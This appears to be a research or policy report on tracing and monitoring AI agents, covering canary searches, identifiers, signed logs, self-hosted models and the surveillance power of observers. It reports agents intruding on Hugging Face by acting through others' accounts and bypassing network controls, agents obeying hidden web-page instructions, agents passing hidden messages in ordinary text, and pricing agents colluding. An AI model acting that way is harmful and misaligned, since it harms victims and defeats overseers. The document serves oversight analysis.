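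The protocol doesn't cover agents that run their own models, so it could trace A but not B, which is self-hosted. Many deployers use open-weight models hosted by another company, and the protocol can cover their agents because the host can search its logs like any other provider.

Finally, Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider is honest, which is harder to accept when the provider is also the deployer, as OpenAI was in July. OpenAI would have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' calls, and then report a match that implicated itself.

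Hugging Face probably couldn't have planted a canary in time, since the attack took place mostly over a weekend. But an authority doesn't always have to plant one, because under Chocron and colleagues' definition, any sufficiently long text that the agent read can serve as a lexical canary if no other session contains it. OpenAI's agents had posted Hugging Face's credentials to one another, so the credentials were in many sessions at OpenAI and should have been in nobody else's. Once Hugging Face had cancelled the credentials, it could have asked the large providers to search for them. The two companies eventually made the connection by matching credentials, but by chance and several days later.

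A canary could also help trace a cascade. If A repeated B's reference code to a third agent, the code would also appear in that agent's session, and the timestamps would show the order in which it spread. This is untested, because Chocron and colleagues' experiments concern single agents. The code's spread would also complicate attribution, because several accounts would match and most of their owners would have done nothing wrong. Similarly, if an agent obeyed instructions hidden in a web page, the search would find the account of the hijacked agent's owner, not the attacker's.

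### Standing identifiers

A canary search starts after something has gone wrong. Agents could instead carry an identifier all the time, as Chan and colleagues proposed. Web Bot Auth uses such an identifier for the company that runs an agent. A victim could then see whom to contact without searching any logs. Two victims could also compare identifiers to see whether the same agent, or at least the same company's agents, had visited both.

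Identifiers don't depend on a model provider, so they also work for self-hosted agents. The supplier could give B one even though B's model runs on the supplier's own server. But someone has to attach the identifier, and the deployers whose agents most need tracing have the least reason to do it. OpenAI's agents acted through other people's accounts and went around the company's network controls, so an identifier added by those controls could have been missing from the traffic that reached Hugging Face. A site can refuse agents without identifiers only if it can recognise them as agents.

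### Signed logs that both sides keep

Two deployers who expect to do business can go further and keep a shared record. In the hinge purchase, a signed log could work like this:

1. A offers to buy 400 hinges at 60 cents each. Its software makes an entry with the time, a number for the whole exchange and a hash of the message, then signs the entry.
2. B's software checks that the hash matches the message it received, adds its own signature and returns the entry. Both sides keep a copy.
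3. The next entry includes a hash of the previous one. If the workshop later deleted the seventh message, the eighth entry would no longer fit.
4. When A pays and files its order, it attaches the number of the exchange, so that the card payment and the marketplace order lead back to the same twelve messages.

If the supplier later claimed that A had ordered 4,000 hinges, the workshop could produce the original message, and anyone with the signed entry could check that its hash matched. The two companies could prevent later changes to the log, and keep the negotiation private, by giving a third party only the hashes. The signatures prove who agreed to each entry, but not that the entry is true, so two companies that wanted to fix prices could sign an innocent-looking log and agree on the real terms by telephone.

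Signed logs require both deployers to use the same format and to have keys that others can trace to a real company. A marketplace could make this a condition of joining, but in an open environment nobody can require a log at all. Reid and colleagues warn that conflicting incentives cause new kinds of failure when several organisations share an environment. For example, a marketplace member whose agent has caused harm might delay handing over its half of the log.

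| | Canary search | Standing identifier | Signed logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it links | An agent's action to a model provider's session and account | An agent's separate visits to one another, and to whoever registered the identifier | Two deployers' records of the same message |
| Who must take part | The model provider, and an authority that can supply text the agent has read | Whoever runs the agent, and the site that checks the identifier | Both deployers |
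| When it has to be in place | The provider must keep logs and agree to search them, but the agent needs no preparation | Before the agent acts | Before the agents interact |
| Works for self-hosted agents | No | If the deployer is willing | If both deployers are willing |
| Works without the deployer's consent | Often | No | No |

Partial adoption would weaken signed logs the most, because both parties to an interaction must keep them. If 40% of deployers did, only 16% of interactions (40% of 40%) would have a log with both signatures. If providers that handle 40% of agents agreed to canary searches, an authority could hope to trace 40% of harmful agents, whoever their victims were. Identifiers on 40% of agents would allow the same share to be traced only if harmful agents were as likely as others to carry one. A marketplace that required signed logs could do much better than 16% among its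 own members, but an outsider who broke into a member's system would leave no signature.

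## Agents and interactions that no observer sees

Canary searches, identifiers and signed logs connect records that somebody already has. Some agents leave few records outside their deployer's machines, and some interactions leave none. These agents and interactions are hard to count, and how much they matter depends partly on who runs the agents.

### Open-weight and self-hosted

"Open-weight" describes who can obtain a model, and "self-hosted" describes where an agent runs. A deployer who owns no suitable hardware can still use an open-weight model by paying an inference company to run it. Chocron and colleagues give Fireworks AI and OpenRouter as examples of companies that serve such models. An inference company receives the same text that the provider of a closed model would, and can tie each call to an account.

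| How the agent gets its model | Who can record the model calls | Who else knows that a machine is running |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | The model provider | The cloud host, if the agent's software runs on a rented machine |
| Open-weight model through an inference company | The inference company | The cloud host, as above |
| Open-weight model on a rented machine | Normally only the deployer | The cloud host |
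| Open-weight model on the deployer's own machine | Only the deployer | Nobody |

The developer of an open-weight model receives none of these calls unless it also sells access to the model. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, a security firm's research group, compares the model's parameters to ordinary software files, which people copy, modify and build into systems the developer will never see.

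### Who can still see B

In the hinge purchase, B runs an open-weight model on the supplier's own server, so no model provider has an account for it. Other parties can still record something about B at particular moments:

| Moment | Who can record it | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier downloads the model | The site that distributes it | That someone at this address has a copy |
| The supplier lists B | Registry operator | B's address and what it offers |
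| A looks B up | Registry operator | That somebody may want to buy |
| A and B exchange messages | Network in front of B; A's model provider | What B says |
| B checks a rival's prices | The rival's website | That the supplier's server requested a page |
| A pays | The banks and the card network | The supplier's name and the amount |
| A files the order | Marketplace | The supplier's name and the terms A reports |

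Only the supplier can record what B does between these moments. If the supplier tells B to quote small workshops 10% more than large ones, that instruction stays on the supplier's server. The network in front of B could infer it by comparing quotes, but only after B had dealt with many customers.

B appears in so many rows because it sells to strangers. If the supplier also had a self-hosted agent that sorted its invoices, that agent might appear only in the first row.

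### Counting exposed model servers

The best direct evidence about self-hosted models comes from internet scans, most of which look for Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. A standard installation accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, but some setups let anyone on the internet connect.

In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the whole IPv4 address space (the older set of internet addresses) for Ollama servers almost every day for a year. They asked each server that responded for its list of models and Ollama version, but sent no prompts. They found 10,473 exposed addresses on the first day, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last.

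The count for the whole year was 152,137 different addresses, more than nine times the number on the last day. About a quarter appeared on only one day, and the median address appeared on five days. Some addresses probably belonged to short-lived machines, while others may have belonged to a single server whose address kept changing. A server that got a new address every week would be counted 52 times. The yearly total is therefore a poor estimate of how many servers exist at once.

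SentinelLABS and Censys found a similar total, 175,108 hosts over 293 days, but only about 23,000 of them formed a persistent core. That core is close in size to the 21,100 hosts that Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports for a single day in September 2025.

Differences in method can look like growth in the number of exposed servers. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that the same search of Shodan, another index of internet-connected machines, found 1,139 exposed Ollama servers in September 2025 and more than 25,000 in April 2026. The author thinks better indexing explains only part of the rise. It probably explains most of it, since Censys had already found 21,100 hosts that September. Xu and colleagues measured growth of 53% over the year they studied.

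Ollama is only one of several programs for serving models. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) searched for 15 such programs and found 320,102 public services.

None of these figures is a count of agents. SentinelLABS reports that 48% of hosts advertised a model that could call tools. If the same share applied to the last day of Xu and colleagues' scan, about 7,700 servers could have run a model for an agent. Each might have served many agents or none. By January 2026, about 6,400 servers a day listed SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model that is probably too small to run a useful agent.

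Many of the exposed self-hosted servers are also partly visible to the companies that host them. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of Xu and colleagues' daily observations. These companies have billing records for the machines and can switch them off.

The largest group the scans miss is servers that aren't exposed to the internet. The scan by Xu and colleagues couldn't reach servers behind firewalls, home routers or login systems, so it would miss any company server that was properly secured. It also excluded newer IPv6 addresses and servers on non-standard ports. If 16,000 Ollama servers were exposed, the total would be 160,000 if that were one in ten, or 16 million if it were one in a thousand. The scans can't be used to choose between these figures. Combining two scans wouldn't help, because neither could have found a server that accepts no outside connections.

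### What model routers and capability tests add

A router such as OpenRouter could count the share of its calls that go to open-weight models, which would show how popular those models are with customers who pay someone else to run them. A rise in that share, even from 10% to 50%, would not show that more agents run unobserved, because self-hosted agents make no calls through a router, and every call the router counts leaves a record with the router and usually with an inference company.

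Capability tests help estimate what an unseen agent might be able to do. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its combined index of test results was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, points out that Epoch's index relies on simple test set-ups, without the agent software that models are trained to use. That could bias the estimate in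 either direction.

Epoch's figure also describes open-weight models wherever they run. The largest are too big for most deployers' own hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI. Even at four bits per parameter, the parameters alone would need 1,400 GB of memory, or about 18 of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 chips. Most of the model's users will probably rent access and so leave records. On the exposed servers that SentinelLABS studied, the most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, at most 0.5% as many as Kimi K3.

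Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a finding from August 2025 that is a better guide for a small firm with one server. Models that fit on consumer graphics chips were a year or less behind the best models. B could therefore be up to a year behind A, while a large company with its own data centre might be only a few months behind.

### Agents inside one company

Some interactions are invisible from outside, whichever model the agents use. Suppose the supplier adds a stock agent and a pricing agent, and B consults both before each quote. The three might exchange a thousand messages a day on the supplier's network. Outsiders would see only B's messages to customers, and a communication graph built from those messages would show only one of the three agents.

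If the agents used a hosted model, its provider would receive their messages but might not recognise them as a conversation between agents. If the provider and the deployer are the same company, there may be no outside record. The agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, ran on OpenAI's closed models, and outside researchers could study their message board only because OpenAI let them.

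Chan and colleagues argue that visibility into internal agents may matter most at organisations crucial to society, such as banks and cloud companies. A bank's agents could influence thousands of loans without messaging another company's agent. The bank can log everything, but it may not understand the logs. Reid and colleagues warn that communication between agents may gradually become impossible for people to understand, and that oversight may become overloaded before anyone can intervene.

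### Private channels between two deployers

The workshop and the supplier might connect their systems directly. Companies already do this with ordinary software, for example to let a customer's stock system place orders with a supplier. A would no longer need the registry or the marketplace. If the two firms settled their accounts monthly, the bank would record only one payment a month.

A's model provider could still read the whole exchange, including B's side. If the workshop replaced A's model with a self-hosted one, only the two deployers could read the content. Network carriers could record that the companies exchanged data, but the traffic would look much like any other connection between their systems.

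Most such channels are probably harmless, and the two companies have good reasons to keep their prices from competitors. A channel becomes a problem when the companies use it to make an agreement that harms someone else. Another supplier that kept losing orders couldn't tell whether B was cheaper or whether A had agreed never to ask anyone else for a quote. Under federated governance, members can agree to report their direct connections. Without such an agreement, a regulator would have to ask each company.

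Even an observer who can read every message between agents in full could still miss information they pass to each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites experiments by Motwani and colleagues in which language-model agents exchanged hidden information in ordinary-looking text.

### Coordination without a message

Pricing agents can affect one another without communicating. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which several sellers each used a simple learning program to set prices. Each program tried different prices and gradually favoured those that had earned more. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't told to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than they would have under normal competition.

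If two suppliers both sell hinges for $5 and one drops its price to $4.50, it wins extra orders until the other matches it, and then both earn less on every hinge. A program that has been through this several times may learn that price cuts don't pay. Idowu and colleagues say that collusion is easier when a few sellers meet repeatedly and can watch each other's behaviour, and when new competitors struggle to enter the market.

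Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that where two or three competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms weren't language models, so the study can't establish that agents like A and B would behave the same way. It does suggest that software can weaken competition without exchanging messages, in which case an observer who recorded every message wouldn't detect it.

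The evidence was in the prices instead. Idowu and colleagues describe how electricity regulators already search bids and prices for warning signs, such as prices that bunch together or generators that withhold capacity at the same time. Authorities that oversee public contracts use machine learning similarly. These methods use market results, so they apply equally to people, hosted agents and self-hosted agents.

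A price pattern is usually only a reason to investigate further. An investigator would next read the agents' reasoning, and would need files from both hinge suppliers if both hosted their own agents. Even with those files, it may be unclear which part of an agent's training or instructions led to the high price. Idowu and colleagues also point out that a deployer can modify or restart an agent so easily that a penalty attached to the old version may have no effect.

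Some remedies do not need those files. Chica and colleagues ran a simulation in which they penalised a pricing program whenever its price was above the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty increased. The rule required only price data, but in a real market it would also penalise a seller who charged more for a better product.

### Do harmful agents gather where nobody looks?

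Chan and colleagues point out that malicious people could choose to run agents without a deployer company to keep regulators from seeing them. If many do, an observer that covers 90% of agents would cover less than 90% of the risk.

The size of the effect depends on three quantities. Let *u* be the share of agents that nobody can record. Let *k* be how many times likelier a harmful agent is to be unseen than an average agent, and let *h* be the harm an unseen harmful agent does, divided by the harm a recorded one does. Then

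coverage of risk = (1 − *ku*) ÷ (1 − *ku* + *kuh*)

For an observer that misses 10% of agents, the formula gives:

| | Unseen agents do half the harm (*h* = 0.5) | Equal harm (*h* = 1) | Twice the harm (*h* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| *k* = 2 | 89% | 80% | 67% |
| *k* = 5 | 67% | 50% | 33% |

Covering 90% of agents can therefore mean covering anywhere from 33% to 95% of the risk. The argument holds only if *k* is well above 1 and *h* is not very small.

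**Do harmful deployers prefer to be unseen?** Some evidently don't. Chocron and colleagues say that malicious operators, like everyone else, use hosted models because they are convenient and more capable, and give as one example the state-sponsored group that used Claude Code for espionage. Such cases are a biased sample, though. Anthropic could find that campaign because the calls went through its systems, and no provider could have reported a similar campaign on a self-hosted model. Some serious attackers do use hosted models, so the known cases show that *k* isn't enormous, but they can't show whether it is 1 or 5.

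SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions that removed a model's safety restrictions, about 0.1% of the total. This is a lower bound because the scan could read only some hosts' instructions. Removing restrictions doesn't prove a harmful purpose, and people also self-host for good reasons. For example, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The more legitimate users an unseen place has, the lower *k* is.

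The argument from choice doesn't apply to accidents. A shop whose price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's server didn't choose its model to avoid being caught. Poor maintenance could still make accidents more common among self-hosted agents. Xu and colleagues tracked servers running versions of Ollama older than the fix for one of five known security flaws. At most 2.9% had upgraded by the end of the study. But exposed servers are probably worse maintained than those a scan can't reach.

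The best hosted models are clearly ahead of open-weight models at cyberattacks, the area where tests are most detailed. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out. AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

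This lowers *h*, but perhaps only for a while. With a lag of half a year, a task that only hosted models can do in January may be possible with an open-weight model by July. Defenders will have better models by then, which helps if they have time to use them, but they don't always. In another Epoch study, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Some serious attacks are thus already possible with a model that anyone can download, though running it still requires suitable hardware.

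Unseen agents could also do more harm because they are harder to stop. When a model runs on its owner's machine, nobody outside can suspend it the way a provider can suspend an account. SentinelLABS notes that the usual ways to shut down a cloud server often don't exist for home networks and small hosting companies.

**An agent usually can't do much harm without contacting anyone.** To steal data it has to reach the victim's server, and to commit fraud it needs a way to be paid. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that banks, websites and other services could demand identification before dealing with an agent. This is a strong argument against the idea that self-hosted agents are completely invisible. Of the cases above, only agents inside one company could cause serious harm without outside contact, for example by denying loans unfairly, and the people affected would still see the decisions.

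But contact with a service often comes too late to prevent the harm. The provider of a hosted model may see an attack being planned, whereas the victim of a self-hosted agent sees only the attack. The victim may also be unable to trace the attack. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the hosts it found, depending on the method, and even knowing the network isn't enough to identify the person using it.

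The selection argument is therefore strongest for deliberate harm that an observer hopes to prevent by reading an agent's plans. It is weaker for accidents, and for harm that a bank or website can block when the agent makes contact. Observers can't estimate *k* from their own records, but victims' reports could provide some evidence. If victims reported 100 attacks by agents and model providers could trace 60 of them to accounts, at most 40 would have come from self-hosted agents. The true number could be much lower, because a provider might have deleted its logs or declined to search them.

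## The surveillance power each position gives

An observer that misses most interactions between agents can still learn a great deal about particular people. Surveillance power is the ability to learn about people from their agents' records and to act on it, or to be made to hand it over. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that watching the customers of a few compute providers would amount to watching much of society. They also warned that if services accepted only agents from certified companies, users could find themselves locked in to those companies. Their concern can be set out as four premises:

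1. A record of an agent is also a record of the person or company it acts for.
2. A few companies hold the positions from which anyone can collect these records, and people can't easily avoid them.
3. Those companies can refuse service, favour their own products or trade on what they see.
4. Courts and governments can make them disclose the records.

If all four are true, better coverage of agents also means more power over people.

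### Records of agents as records of people

The more an agent does for someone, the more its records reveal about that person. Chan and colleagues argue that agents could be easier to watch than people, because one company often handles everything an agent does. Someone who changes banks, looks for a flat and asks about a divorce would normally deal with three organisations, but if one agent does all three, its model provider could have a record of everything.

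That record can include things the person never did. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that developers can read the intermediate reasoning agents use to plan their actions. If someone has an agent compare divorce lawyers and then decides to stay married, the model provider may have a record of the comparison even though no lawyer or court does.

Using several specialised agents doesn't necessarily limit what one company can see. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a user with one agent for scheduling, another for financial planning and a third for browsing the web. Each might use only the information it needs. But if the same company operates all three, it could combine their data, and a single breach could expose all of it.

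Agents' records can also mislead observers about people. An agent may take steps that its deployer never asked for, or obey instructions hidden in a web page. Kolt notes that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. Many records also contain little about anyone's private life, since nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy were for software engineering.

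These limits make the records weaker evidence, but they don't protect people much. If a lender turned down a customer because an agent had searched for debt advice, the customer would lose the loan even if the search was a mistake. The first premise is most convincing for personal assistants with access to email, calendars and money. A company's agents are more likely to reveal trade secrets, such as the lowest price the hardware supplier would accept for its hinges.

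### Few companies, and the cost of leaving

There is good evidence that a few companies dominate some positions. For example, three companies stood in front of 75% of the endpoints in Dangol's crawl. But each position gives only a partial view, and rival companies don't normally pool their records. As calculated earlier, coverage falls quickly when an observer needs to see both ends of an interaction.

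An observer with low coverage of the population can still have nearly complete coverage of one person, so low coverage protects an individual less than it protects someone trying to hide a cascade. Suppose a model provider handles 20% of agents, and agents choose their counterparties at random. The provider can see both ends of only 4% of interactions. But if a customer's only agent uses that provider, the provider can record one end of everything the agent does, including what other people's agents say to it.

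People who avoid a model provider still appear in its records. If the provider serves 20% of agents, and someone's agent uses a different provider but deals with ten other agents, the chance that at least one of the ten uses this provider is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Switching providers hides an agent's reasoning from the old provider, but not the messages it sends to agents that still use that provider.

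How easily a deployer can leave depends on the position:

| Position | What it can reveal about people | How easily they can leave | What the holder can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Plans, reasoning and options they rejected | Fairly easily if the agent can use another model; less so if it relies on the provider's tools or stored sessions | Model calls, which stops the agent unless it has another model |
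| Cloud host | When their agents run and how much computing they use; with a managed service, each step | Easily for a small agent on a rented machine; a managed agent may need rebuilding | The machine and the files on it |
| Registry or gateway | What they look for and whom they contact | Easily for a buyer who already has addresses; less so for a seller who needs to be found | A listing, or messages that pass through the gateway |
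| Payment network | Whom they pay, when and how much | Only if the seller accepts another way to pay | Payments |
| Platform, or the network in front of a site | What they read, write and order there | With difficulty if their customers are on the platform; visitors can't choose a site's network | An account, or requests to every site the network protects |

The model provider has the closest view of an agent, but it may be one of the easier companies to leave. A deployer can switch providers, or run an open-weight model if it has suitable hardware and can accept a weaker model. The company that runs the network in front of a website sees less of an agent's purpose, but the website chose that company, so the deployer can avoid it only by avoiding the site.

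Certification could make it harder for users to leave a company in any of these positions. Chan and colleagues consider a case where useful services accept only agents from certified deployers. People would then feel pressure to use those companies, even if the companies kept excessive logs or their agents worked badly in the user's language. Governments might also demand more logging as a condition of certification, or the companies might influence the rules in their own favour.

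Chan and colleagues suggest open-source software that lets people add identifiers to agents they run themselves. Independent bodies could certify the identifiers, much as the non-profit Let's Encrypt issues free certificates for secure websites. If services accepted these certificates, this would address the lock-in without giving up identifiers. Critics of Cloudflare's programme fear that services will accept only a few large signers, which would keep users locked in.

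### Refusing, favouring and trading

Refusal is the best documented of the three powers. According to Anthropic (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same period it received about 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the appeals. That percentage can't be applied to all bans, because people who appeal are probably more likely than others to have been banned by mistake, and some wrongly banned users may not appeal. The figures also don't separate chatbot users from businesses whose agents stopped working.

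Most of these bans may well have been justified. A provider needs to be able to refuse service to stop an account from using its model in an attack. But a banned deployer can move to a self-hosted model, which the provider can't monitor.

Governments can influence whom a company serves. Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said it did so at the US government's request; no court order was needed.

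Favouring one's own products would be harder to detect. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could subtly benefit their developers, as large online platforms have favoured their own products. Kolt raises the related case of a company that operates both the buyer's agent and the seller's.

Suppose one company runs both A and B and takes a 5% commission on sales. The workshop would pay up to $280 for its hinges, and the supplier would accept as little as $200. If the company steered the agents towards $280 instead of $200, its commission would rise by only $4, from $10 to $14, while the workshop would pay $80 more. Neither deployer would have an obvious reason to complain, because the price would be within the limits both had given their agents. An outsider could find the bias only by comparing many negotiations.

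A company could also trade on what it sees. Dangol's staged races showed that metadata alone can be enough to front-run an agent. A model provider could do this more easily because it could read the agent's plan before the agent acted.

Contracts can forbid this, and a company caught cheating its customers could lose far more than it gained, which is a good reason to expect large providers to avoid crude front-running. These deterrents work less well against small biases, which customers may never discover. The evidence for the third premise is uneven. Companies publish the number of accounts they ban, but Chan and colleagues and Kolt only raise self-preference as a possibility, and Dangol demonstrated front-running only in an experiment.

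### Courts that order companies to keep and produce logs

A copyright case against OpenAI shows how a company can lose control of its users' records. The New York Times and other publishers claim that OpenAI trained its models on their work without permission. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). She wanted to know whether users' deleted chats contained a disproportionate amount of evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

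OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered consumer ChatGPT conversations and API content. Many agents use the API. Users who had deleted a conversation, or relied on OpenAI to delete it after 30 days, were not parties to the lawsuit.

OpenAI objected, but the court thought it too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. The two sides later agreed to end the general duty as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep most of the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to continue saving the outputs of certain accounts.

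According to the lawyer Andrew Lee's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), the publishers then asked for 120 million logged conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work. Judge Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, so OpenAI had to produce the whole sample.

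The court accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests in their conversations but considered those interests adequately protected, because the sample was limited, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and an existing order restricted how the parties could use the evidence. Judge Stein also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phone calls had been wiretapped, because the users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI. He noted that OpenAI legally owns the logs, according to *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance obligeant OpenAI*, which relays Bloomberg's report.

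The point about voluntary messages covers only one side of a conversation between agents. In the hinge purchase, the workshop chose A's model provider and sent it text, but the supplier sent its messages to A and may not know the provider exists. An order to produce A's logs would also disclose B's words. A court might still find that the supplier accepted this risk by dealing with an agent, but it would need a different argument from the one about ChatGPT users.

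The dispute also shows how hard it can be for outsiders to establish what data an observer has. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. They also claimed that OpenAI had built an internal collection of about 78 million anonymised conversations before the lawsuit began (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). In its reply, OpenAI denied breaking the preservation order or misrepresenting its search tools (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). An ordinary customer has little chance of finding out what a provider can search if well-funded publishers need years of litigation to do it.

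### Government requests

Governments can also ask for the records of a particular account. OpenAI distinguishes content requests, such as search warrants for what a user typed, from non-content requests, such as subpoenas for a name, email address or payment details. It also receives emergency requests, where someone may be in danger of death or serious injury. The figures come from its reports for late 2024 and late 2025 and from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page:

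| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

Requests to OpenAI for data rose elevenfold in a year and a half, although the company's growth could explain part of the increase. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 209 of the 309 requests, or 68%. The figures don't show how many of the requests concerned agents.

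Model providers still receive few government requests for data. Anthropic reported one in the second half of 2024, for which it provided no data, and none in the first half of 2025. By comparison, Google received more than 107,000 in the United States alone in 2022. Anthropic believes agencies should ask the customer directly where possible. OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process consistent with international human rights, except in emergencies.

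Companies may also restrain governments. Alan Rozenshtein, in *Surveillance Intermediaries*, argues that government surveillance depends on the cooperation of companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which have financial and ideological reasons to resist. They can insist on formal procedures and go to court, design products that make surveillance harder, or rally the public and legislators against it. In 2016, Apple challenged an order to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. A company that holds the records of a thousand AI agents might likewise contest a government request for them, even if the people using those agents couldn't afford lawyers.

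Under this argument, companies have a useful role, but people's privacy depends on company decisions they don't control. Rozenshtein also recognises that a company weakens voters' control over surveillance policy when it redesigns its product so that the government can't carry out lawful surveillance. A company's resistance can strengthen that control when it brings in Congress, the courts or the public.

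The request counts also leave out some ways governments obtain information. OpenAI can report national security requests only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for late 2025. It also sends information without being asked. In the first half of 2026 it made 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. These reports have an unusually strong justification, but they show how much information can leave a company once it scans for something.

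Agencies can also buy data, so a company that resists warrants can't protect data that another company sells. MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026) summarises a court brief in which civil liberties groups say that US agencies collect Americans' data in bulk, partly through commercial purchases.

In *The New Writs of Assistance*, Samuel is concerned with how governments could use this access, as well as how they use it now. He argues that network companies know so much that their help would hugely increase a government's capacity for surveillance, which could cause serious social harm even in a democracy. With agents, a government might first request basic account details, which are already what governments most often seek from Cloudflare, according to its *Transparency Report*. Once the government had matched an agent to an account, it could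 ask other observers for that customer's payments and conversations.

The fourth premise is therefore well supported. Requests to OpenAI don't amount to mass surveillance, but courts have already ordered it to keep data that would otherwise have been deleted and to release millions of conversations at once.

### A public record of every trade

A public authority could require everyone to report to one database instead of relying on private companies. US stock markets have tried this. After the crash of May 2010, regulators took almost five months to publish a full reconstruction because the records were spread across many exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to create the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

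Brokers began reporting to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in 2020. It records each order for a listed share or option, any change or cancellation, the brokers and exchanges that handle the order, and any resulting trade. Each customer has a code that stays the same across brokers, so regulators can recognise an investor who trades through several of them. CAT therefore solves, for securities trading, the linkage problem that makes it hard to combine different observers' records of AI agents.

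It also records the trades of millions of people who are not suspected of wrongdoing. In 2024 the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal advocacy group, sued on behalf of investors, arguing that collecting everyone's trades without a warrant was an unconstitutional search. Supporters can reply that brokers already had to keep trading records for regulators, and that nobody can find manipulation spread across several brokers by looking at only one. But with a complete database, a regulator can search for a reason to investigate someone instead of needing one before it requests their records.

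The SEC has reduced the personal information in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In 2020 it allowed the system to operate without Social Security numbers, and in February 2025 it exempted brokers from reporting most individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Regulators can still track a customer by code and ask the broker for the name when they need it. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's arrangement for dividing CAT's costs. CAT was still operating at the end of 2025, but its funding and scope remained in dispute.

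An audit trail for agents could use codes instead of names. A regulator could search the record of payments between agents for money moving in a circle, and ask for the deployers' names only if it found something suspicious. The data still wouldn't be anonymous, because a person's pattern of payments and contacts could reveal who they were.

Other parts would be harder to copy. Brokers must have a licence and follow reporting rules, but anyone can run an agent. A trade also has a standard form, with a price, quantity and time, whereas two agents can discuss anything. A compulsory database might work for agents in a regulated marketplace, but it would miss private channels and self-hosted agents whose deployers didn't report. It would also give attackers a single place to steal all the records it held.

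A narrower rule would collect less information. Chan and colleagues mention that the US regulator for futures markets collects identifying information about traders above a certain volume, so it can combine their accounts at different brokers. A similar threshold for agents could exempt the furniture workshop but include a firm with 5,000 negotiating agents. But the threshold would miss a cascade that passed through thousands of small deployers, and a large firm might split its activity to stay under the limit.

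### Remedies and what they cost in coverage

Collecting less data protects people most reliably. Proton VPN, which hides its customers' internet addresses, received 47 legally binding requests for user information in the first half of 2026. CyberInsider (2026) reports that it denied them all because it keeps no logs that could identify the users. A model provider could similarly process messages without storing them.

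A provider that stored no text would lose much of its coverage. It couldn't notice that two suppliers' agents had raised the price of hinges together over three months, or search for a canary after an attack. If it kept only metadata, it would still have a graph of which agents communicated with each other, and Dangol's experiments suggest that even this can reveal what agents are doing.

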